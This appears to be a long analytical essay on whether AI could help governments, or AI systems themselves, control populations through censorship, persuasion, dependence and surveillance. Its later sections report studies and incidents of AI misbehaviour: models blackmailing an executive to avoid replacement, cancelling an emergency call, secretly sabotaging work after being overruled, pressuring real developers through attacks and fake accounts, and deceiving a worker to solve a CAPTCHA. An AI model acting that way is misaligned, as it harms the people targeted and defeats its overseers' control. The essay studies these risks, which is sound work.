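China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human censors to monitor without AI. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, explains that the big platforms now use AI to scan text, pictures and video as people post them. The software blocks clear violations, and people decide the doubtful cases.

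Chinese chatbots are censored at several levels. The models learn from Chinese text that censors have already filtered and that contains a good deal of propaganda. Regulations also require every model on the domestic market to avoid forbidden subjects, and Pan says refusals rose clearly after these rules came in. The government sets the standard and leaves companies to meet it, as it does with social media. The app itself can also censor conversations. When Pan asked the chatbot DeepSeek to help plan a family visit to the Great Wall, the app deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices, after Mao Zedong came up.

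People still get around the censorship. They use puns, words that sound alike and references that only other Chinese people would understand, and they invent new ones when the censors learn to spot the old ones. In 2022, protesters against COVID restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the software no words to match. Censorship also leaves AI with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so a person with the right skills can remove some of the political restrictions.

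The censorship still has some effect, because a pun understood by a few thousand people is no substitute for open news of a protest. But the system is expensive. A Taiwanese defence institute, which is not a neutral observer, estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan (about $199 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost.

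### Would it work without rivals?

Pan is less worried about AI persuasion than many of her colleagues. AI has made information almost free to produce, but people have no more time to read it than before. In an election, every party will use the same tools to compete for that time, so the messages may largely cancel out. She doubts that the large effects in experiments would show up in actual turnout or votes, and the eight-week study, published later, supports her. Roberts says research has not found large effects from targeting messages at individuals so far, though targeting might matter for a few important people. That exception should worry opponents of a dictatorship, because they may depend on a few people to protest first.

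People also adjust for the bias in propaganda, and adults who have lived under one party all their lives have had a lot of practice at it. Rory Truex, who interviewed the two researchers, said that in his own unpublished work, Chinese readers knew the People's Daily was a mouthpiece but could still learn from it by correcting for its bias.

But a dictatorship can silence its rivals, so their messages need not cancel out its own. The German evidence suggests that this matters. Radio reduced the Nazi vote when the government kept the party off the air, and increased it once the Nazis controlled broadcasting. Hitler's speeches made a measurable difference in only one election, when his opponent stayed at home. Pan accepts part of this argument. She thinks that if people relied on a few models for most of what they know, whoever controlled those models would have "a lot of sway".

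Propaganda has limits even when rivals are silenced. Five weeks of Nazi radio added about three points to the Nazi vote while every rival party or newspaper was under attack, and later broadcasts turned some listeners against the message. A monopoly doesn't make people pay attention either. Many Chinese viewers ignore the evening news on state television.

A government could get around that by making the conversation compulsory. It might require officials to spend ten minutes a week discussing the leader's speeches with a chatbot, and students to do the same in order to graduate. The 21-point effect of one open conversation suggests that this could change more minds than any newspaper, at least among people who do not already hate the government. Chinese universities already require students to attend political education lectures. Students who have had more of this education are no more satisfied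 with the system of government, but they are more likely to believe that the state is firmly in control and less willing to take part in dissent.

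## Could people be controlled through dependence on AI?

Students who must attend political lectures to graduate have a reason to go even if the lectures never persuade them, because they need the degree. This is control through dependence, and AI could extend it by giving people more things to need. But dependence alone does not create control. A power cut hurts everyone who relies on electricity, and nobody can avoid it by behaving well. To control people this way, someone must be able to take a thing away from one person and leave it with others. The person who depends on it must also know what to do to keep it, and have nowhere else to get it.

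People could come to depend on AI, or on whoever runs it, in four ways:

- Emotional: they rely on a chatbot for company or comfort, which the company behind it can change or shut down.
- Informational: they rely on a few models for facts and advice, and the owner, or a government that regulates the owner, can refuse to answer or alter the answers.
- Practical: they need digital accounts and permits to pay, travel or enter buildings, which a government, court or bank can block.
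- Economic: they live on money from a government or from the owners of AI, because their own work is no longer worth much.

### Companions that ask people to stay

A survey cited in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of American AI users have turned to AI for emotional support. Many did not intend to do so. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email and end up complaining about a colleague.

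In the largest controlled study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who talked for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the longer chats. The researchers assigned topics at random, and people given personal topics became slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

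The randomly assigned topics also changed whom people said they would rather confide in. Shi and colleagues report that among people assigned personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for talking to AI rose by 11.6 percent. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whether participants then stopped calling their friends.

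Everyone in that study used a chatbot, and trials that also included people who didn't use one have found less to worry about. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games were more habit-forming, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Texting another student reduced loneliness, while a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

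Longer studies have less favorable results for chatbots but cannot establish cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent somewhat less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers measured both in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn to the app. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single survey question but not on a broader measure, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Most people can also stop using chatbots, and 108 of the 439 people in Zhang's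 follow-up had stopped using Character.AI.

Some AI companion apps try to keep users from ending a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a program pose as a user of six such apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies to the goodbye used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none.

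The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds if Jessie hinted that it had one more thing to say. If it begged them not to go because it existed only for them, they stayed for 42. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger led people to write more but did not explain the extra time, and guilt explained neither the extra writing nor the extra time. Of 250 people who replied to a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

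An extra minute of attention may be worth money to a company, but it is far less than obedience. Jessie was a stranger, though, and someone who had confided in a companion for a year might be easier to pressure. When the company behind Replika, another companion app, removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which Replika users felt intense loss after such abrupt changes. But the company changed the app for everyone, so no user could have kept the old version by obeying. A government could make access to a companion depend on good conduct, but none appears to have tried.

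A government would probably gain more from listening to what people tell their chatbots. In Zhang's study, people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots a year later. A companion chatbot that passed these confidences to the police would do the work of a Stasi informer, but one its users had chosen.

### Asking the same few models

Before cable television, most people got their news from a handful of channels, which critics thought too powerful and too easy to co-opt. Social media then split audiences among many sources. Molly Roberts told Truex that AI is concentrating audiences again, because people take their questions to the best models, which a few companies own. China can block ChatGPT, which leaves most people there with Chinese models that the government regulates. Worldwide, text from language models already reaches billions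 of people regularly through chatbots and search engines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that people on Musk's social network X ask Grok thousands of times a day whether a post is true.

Lies told through a chatbot would be harder to expose than lies told on television. Everyone sees the same broadcast, so critics can record it and point out the lies, but a chatbot answers each person separately, and its owner can change the answers without telling anyone. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* reports that researchers who monitor models over time have caught companies making unannounced changes to how their models handle political topics. A chatbot's owner can also see what each person asks, such as how to get a passport quickly, whereas a broadcaster never learns what its viewers are wondering about.

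A government can influence an AI model's answers without owning the model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. They link this to government control of the media, which shapes some of the text that models learn from.

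How much this matters depends on whether people accept what a model says. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases where Claude might distort a user's view of reality, or where users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to it.

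Claude risked seriously distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 such conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and a few later said the words had not felt like their own. The most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. Users rated the worrying conversations more highly than ordinary ones, so a company that trains its models to please people may encourage such conversations.

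Most of the distortion came from Claude agreeing with what users already thought. Nobody was steering them all in one direction, and this evidence doesn't show that anyone could. But people who routinely ask a model what to do would be easier to steer than people who don't.

AI can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. In another experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and more than doubled people's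 confidence. When people could win or lose ten cents on each answer, they asked for advice only slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

People have little reason to suspect a chatbot of lying about the colour of a cartoon turtle. They would probably be warier of a government model on politics, but many political facts are just as hard for one person to check. Someone who would once have admitted not knowing how many people protested yesterday might now accept the first number a chatbot gives. In threshold models of protest, beliefs about turnout can determine whether more people join.

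Sceptics point out that most people rarely ask AI about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. This fits the results of the eight-week experiment with a biased assistant. The paper identifies state control over AI development as a greater concern. On this evidence, people's dependence on AI for information gives whoever controls it some power over what they believe, but affects their behaviour only indirectly, for instance when someone misses a march because they never heard about it.

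Pan noted that governments can become dependent too. A dictatorship that runs its surveillance on Chinese models could lose them if Beijing decided to keep the technology in China, and American companies could cut off access to their models.

### Blacklists, red codes and frozen accounts

China's national social credit system keeps blacklists of people and businesses that have broken particular rules. Many people believe that the government instead gives every citizen a score, which rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones, and politicians have repeated this in European parliaments, as Brussee points out in *China's social credit score*. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* explains that some of the confusion comes from companies' "social credit codes" and people's national identity numbers, which are used for identification, not rating. Sesame Credit, which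 offered rewards and easier loans, was a private company's programme, not part of the national system.

The courts run the best-known blacklist. People who disobey a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. This is a harsh way to collect debts, but a court case comes first, and people can get off the list by paying.

Some local governments do score residents. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* describes one scheme in which officials could adapt the scoring to a new campaign, such as zero-COVID, more easily than they could change the law. Rural residents faced more penalties and had fewer chances to earn rewards. The scheme monitored government employees more closely than anyone else, so it also helped discipline the people who carry out orders.

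The myth about social credit draws attention away from more dangerous systems. China's domestic security platforms were more invasive than social credit and faced far fewer restrictions, according to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*. One example is the platform that helped send people in Xinjiang to camps.

A clearer case of political exclusion occurred during the pandemic. In 2022, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to board trains and enter many buildings. That June, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 uninfected people red. These people were customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings, and many wanted to come to the city to complain. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials. The depositors still held a large protest in July, and within days the government announced that it would start repaying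 them.

Democracies have cut people off from their bank accounts too. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to a truckers' protest that had blocked central Ottawa. Police cleared the streets the same week, so nobody knows how much the freeze contributed to ending the protest.

None of this needed AI. Officials can change a code to red by hand, and a bank can freeze an account with ordinary software. AI would mainly help governments choose whom to cut off, because it could search millions of messages for people planning a protest and match them to their accounts. Of the four kinds of dependence, this one already gives governments the most direct power over behaviour, because they can pick out one person, set a condition and restore access once that person complies. This power is weaker where people can use cash, drive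 themselves or borrow a friend's phone.

### When the state no longer needs workers

Governments have long needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need, perhaps even more than elections, has made states look after their citizens. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army may have to extend political rights.

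They argue that if AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human workers would lose business to those that replaced them, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Wages, which have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, would shrink towards nothing, and governments would depend on taxes on AI profits. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders or overthrow the government. The companies that gained could spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

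People could lose influence through dependence on AI without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. They might even grow richer for a time, on dividends or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people are comfortable but have less and less influence. In the worst case, people would no longer be able to afford food or land.

A strike shows how the balance of power would change. If a million people stop work today, their employers lose output and the government loses tax revenue until they return. If AI did their jobs and each of them lived on a state payment of $1,000 a month, refusing to work would cost the government nothing, while stopping their payments would save it $1 billion a month.

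The nearest precedent is the "rentier state", a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments listen less when they depend on citizens less. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) supported this with data on 113 countries, in which oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to protect dictators only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies.

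If Ross and Andersen are right, AI profits that stayed with private companies or went abroad would not free a government from depending on its own people unless it could tax or seize those profits. Existing institutions also matter. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Oil states also still need human soldiers and police. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion in extra spending, much of it on housing, jobs and wages. His government barely taxed its citizens but still spent heavily to keep them from protesting. A ruler with automated security forces might not do the same, so the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe may be greater than the example of oil states suggests.

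*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while governments still needed millions of workers and soldiers, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. This possibility makes disempowerment less certain, but it does not show that people would be safe if AI advanced enough to replace them.

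Pensioners pose a different problem for the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could vote too, and they might elect a government that shared out the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes have never been people's only source of power. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and a government that ignored an election today would need officials, soldiers and taxpayers to go along with it. Nobody knows whether governments would still respect election results if they no longer needed that cooperation.

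### Does dependence replace fear?

Someone who keeps quiet because the government might stop their income is still afraid of punishment. Practical and economic dependence would therefore work mostly by making threats credible, though it would also make punishment easier. Suspending a payment account takes no police officers, cell or trial, and the government can blame a computer error or an unpaid bill. Mild exclusion could be enough to deter dissent if surveillance caught nearly every dissenter. If people's work were no longer needed, the threat would be even more credible, because the government would lose nothing by carrying it out.

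Like the threat of arrest, these threats fail if obeying does not keep people safe. The Zhengzhou depositors had already lost access to their savings, and the red codes gave them another grievance. A government that cut off thousands of harmless people by mistake would create more protesters like them. It would do better to keep most people comfortable and cut off only a few. Rulers who avoid open repression already use jobs and passports in roughly this way.

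Dependence on AI for information comes closest to replacing fear, since nobody has to frighten people out of joining a protest they never hear about. This form of control through spin would work best on distant events that people cannot check for themselves. It couldn't hide what they experience directly, such as their own payments stopping.

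## Could an AI system control people for its own ends?

Governments, companies and small groups are not the only possible controllers. An AI system might also try to control people for reasons of its own. The usual argument for this has five steps:

1. A misaligned AI has a goal that its makers did not intend, and it can plan how to reach it.
2. People could get in the way, for example by switching the AI off or retraining it, so it has a reason to stop them.
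3. The AI is software on a server. It has no hands, legal authority or police force, so it must act through people or through machines that people control.
4. It can get people's help, or their silence, by persuading, paying, deceiving or threatening them.
5. If it does this well enough to enough people, it controls a population.

The second step does not require an AI that hates people or enjoys power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so even this harmless task gives it a reason to resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer interruptions.

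Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known source for the fourth step. It lists six abilities that could make an AI powerful, including hacking, strategy and what Bostrom calls social manipulation. An AI far better than people at persuasion could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or steer governments and companies. There was little evidence for this at the time. In 2002 the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in two text chats and persuaded both opponents to let it out, but he never published the conversations.

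Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides a similar argument into six premises. Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for each premise and got about a 5 percent chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10 percent. In his account, manipulating people is only one way an AI could gain power, and the argument does not require people to be afraid.

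Sceptics mostly dispute the first step of the argument, that an AI system would have lasting goals of its own. They argue that a language model may have none, and may simply play whatever role the text it is given suggests. Researchers have begun to test this, though mostly in invented settings.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, describes tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an assistant that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own without approval. Its instructions made serving American interests its main goal. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that shared this outlook. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair, though nobody told the models to use this to blackmail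 him.

The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. They then repeated it without giving Alex a goal, and with a replacement that had the same priorities as Alex. The table shows how often some of the models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Replacement with different goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
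| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only replacement, while GPT-4.1 did so only when its goal was also at stake. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. In an even less realistic scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models in that test cancelled the call more than half the time.

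These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives by including emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. They also rewrote the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The prompt put the affair so close to the shutdown that it may have cued the models to connect the two.

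*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the blackmail is poor evidence that models have a lasting wish to survive. A model could still do harm, though, because if it acted out such a story with access to a working email account, it would send a real threat.

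The models might also have misbehaved because they recognised that they were being tested. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. Suspecting a test seems to have made it behave better, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

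### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on this test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both been trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did, so that training seems to have improved its results on the test without fixing the underlying problem.

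Anthropic had more success with training examples in which Claude advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma. In experiments, these reduced misbehaviour as much as practice on the test scenarios did, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Because the examples look very different from the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. But newer models' training data may also include some of the many reports about the blackmail test. Anthropic says its checks still cannot rule out that Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the industry has no settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to seize control, and that good scores may only show that training has taught models to do well on the tests.

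Models continue to misbehave in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one, managers had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one, while ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. More often, models intervened without permission but told the team. In another simulation, models coached people to disclose confidential information, which is closer to using human helpers. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so these rates do not show which model is safest.

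### Pressure on real people

At least two AI agents have put pressure on real people without anyone asking them to. Lynch and colleagues describe one that proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

The other case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that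 it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This is a small version of the fake crowds that governments create online. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested.

These cases involved real targets, so they are stronger evidence than the blackmail tests that AI will try to manipulate people. But they are weaker evidence that AI has goals of its own, because each agent was trying to finish a small job and neither is known to have had any goal after it was done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent misconduct by the company's models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Even *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a critical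 post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that today's systems generally don't try to influence the world beyond the task in front of them. For instance, they don't steer unrelated conversations to send money to causes they like.

### METR's view of the present danger

In August 2026, after a series of such incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for not rating the risk higher. Its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

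METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

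The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found much the same pattern after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. At all four companies, the agents could have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. But as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains, they were too bad at some of the key steps to have done meaningful damage.

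Models that are too limited to do serious harm in secret are also too limited to keep a country in fear, though METR did not examine whether AI could control a population. This reassurance will weaken as models improve, because it depends much more on their limited abilities than on their good behavior.

### From one victim to a whole population

Researchers have seen models resist replacement and threaten people in invented scenarios, and agents deceive and pressure real people. But researchers have not seen an AI pursue a secret goal of its own for months, build up a following, or keep even a small group of people afraid. The fifth step of the argument is therefore conjecture, as is the part of the first step about lasting goals.

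Alex needed one secret, one email and a few minutes, but an AI would have to remember for years who had disobeyed in order to frighten a population. A language model does not normally retain anything between conversations unless other software stores it. That software usually runs on a company's computers, where staff can read or delete the records.

Its copies would also have to work together. Millions of copies of one model can run at once, and their shared training might make them more united than human plotters. But a copy's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, it leaked company documents in 2 to 84 percent of runs, depending on the goal. Copies doing different jobs might have different goals, and any messages between them could expose the plan.

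Punishment is harder still. Most people have no secret as damaging as Johnson's, and a leaked affair would do much less harm if everyone's affairs leaked. Prison and violence are more frightening, but they need guards, police or armed robots. The AI would also have to spare those who obeyed, or they would have little reason to keep obeying.

A dictator can also publicise threats, while an AI that people could still switch off has to keep its threats secret. Suppose each person it threatens has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 99 percent with one victim, 37 percent with 100, and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. An AI could therefore blackmail a few important people early on, but it could not safely frighten a population until it was very hard to shut down.

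Human helpers could supply some of what an AI system lacks, and they might not know they were helping an AI. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model, with some help from the testers, asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Solving a puzzle is a much smaller task than arresting someone, though. Even Xinjiang's surveillance platform depended on officials and police, and an AI would need enforcers who accepted its orders or believed they came from someone else.

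An AI could get all of these things at once by taking control of a regime that already rules by fear. The files, cameras, prisons and police would be in place, and the officers might never learn that the ruler was no longer making the decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are especially vulnerable to this, because an AI would need to manipulate only one suspicious leader. Similarly, an AI that had helped a small group seize power could turn on its allies. Either route seems more plausible to me than an AI frightening a free country from scratch, but neither has happened.

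### Would an AI want people to be afraid?

An AI that could keep a population afraid might still have better options. Ruling by fear takes constant surveillance and punishment, and it can cause a backlash. Deception would often be easier, because people who do not know that an AI is working against them have no reason to resist it. In the takeover that Bostrom imagines, the AI hides its aims and appears cooperative until nobody can stop it. It has little use for fear, because frightening people early would give it away, and once nobody can stop it, it no longer needs their cooperation.

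An AI with its own robots, factories and power stations might ignore people, or kill them if they were in the way. Neither would be control through fear, though either could be a catastrophe, and the killing would be worse than most tyrannies.

Fear would be more useful to an AI that still depended on human workers. Chip factories and power grids need skilled people, and an AI that had openly taken over might threaten these workers to keep them on the job. It would have less reason to do so as machines replaced them, so this kind of rule might last years rather than generations. An AI that only wanted to prevent rivals might threaten just the engineers and officials who could shut it down or build another advanced AI, and leave everyone else alone.

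An AI would have the clearest reason to keep people afraid if its goal concerned how they behave. Suppose a government tells an AI to prevent unrest and judges it by the number of protests. The AI might learn that frightened people protest less, and then resist later attempts to relax the rules that frighten them, because more protests would count as failure. It could do this without seeking power for its own sake, and it would already have the government's police to enforce the rules.

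## What makes control by AI hard to sustain?

A ruler who uses AI to keep people afraid still has to work out whom to punish and find somebody to punish them, as would an AI that had taken the ruler's place. Sceptics argue that AI helps with these tasks less than it seems to, and that fear creates problems of its own. Some of their objections would weaken as AI improved, above all the objection that police may disobey. Others would still apply, and the objection that rulers depend on whoever maintains their machines might even grow stronger for a while as machines took over more of the work.

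### Why frighten people you can persuade?

Many dictators had moved from ruling by fear to ruling by spin before modern AI existed, and AI propaganda might speed up that change. Open repression is expensive and makes enemies. If chatbots could convince people that their ruler was competent, he would have little reason to threaten them.

But persuasion never wins over everyone. A government that persuaded 95 percent of 100 million people would still have five million opponents, and a few thousand of them could start a protest that others joined. The 95 percent figure is generous, given how little eight weeks of covert persuasion achieved in the experiment described earlier. A ruler would probably want to keep the option of using fear against people he could not persuade.

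Fear can also make spin work better. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, study a ruler who can both repress people and manipulate what they know. They find that being able to manipulate information can lead him to repress more. In a 2024 working-paper version, Gehlbach and colleagues cite another model in which propaganda becomes more effective once the government has silenced the most sceptical citizens, because the rest are easier to persuade.

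The working paper also gives the objection some support. A ruler who can easily build as repressive a state as he likes may choose less repression if he can also manipulate information. AI would probably make repression easier to build, so some rulers might become less repressive. But they would still control their people through spin, and a ruler can return to fear quickly, as Putin did in 2022. The objection will grow stronger if AI becomes more persuasive, but it is only a reason to expect less fear, and people could be just as powerless.

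### A million false alarms

Any program that looks for threats has to trade false positives against false negatives. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that a ruler has no safe threshold for flagging people, because flagging too many makes new enemies and flagging too few leaves real ones free. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

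The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 10,000 organisers, and a program classifies both organisers and everyone else correctly 99 percent of the time. It flags 9,900 organisers and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,990,000 people, or 999,900. Only about 1 percent of the roughly 1.01 million people it flags are organisers.

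The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two show a higher and a lower threshold, with invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 99,990 | 6.5% |
| Middle | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1.0% |
| Low | 9,990 | 10 | 4,999,500 | 0.2% |

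If 10,000 officers each checked one person a day, they would need more than three months to check everyone flagged at the middle setting. The government could skip the checks and act on the software's flags alone, but it would then punish everyone flagged by mistake.

A much more accurate program could largely solve this problem, although Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI cannot, because no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. If a program wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag only about 1,000 harmless people, and nine in ten of the people on its list would be organisers. But it may not be possible to identify disloyalty that accurately, because someone who is angry with the government may never act on it, whereas a face either matches a photograph or does not. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well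 when the police already have a suspect. Carrozza and colleagues note that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

A government could also screen people repeatedly. If it ran a second, equally accurate test on the 1.01 million people flagged by the first, 9,801 organisers and 9,999 harmless people would remain. A third test would leave 9,703 organisers and only 100 harmless people. The three rounds together would miss about 300 organisers.

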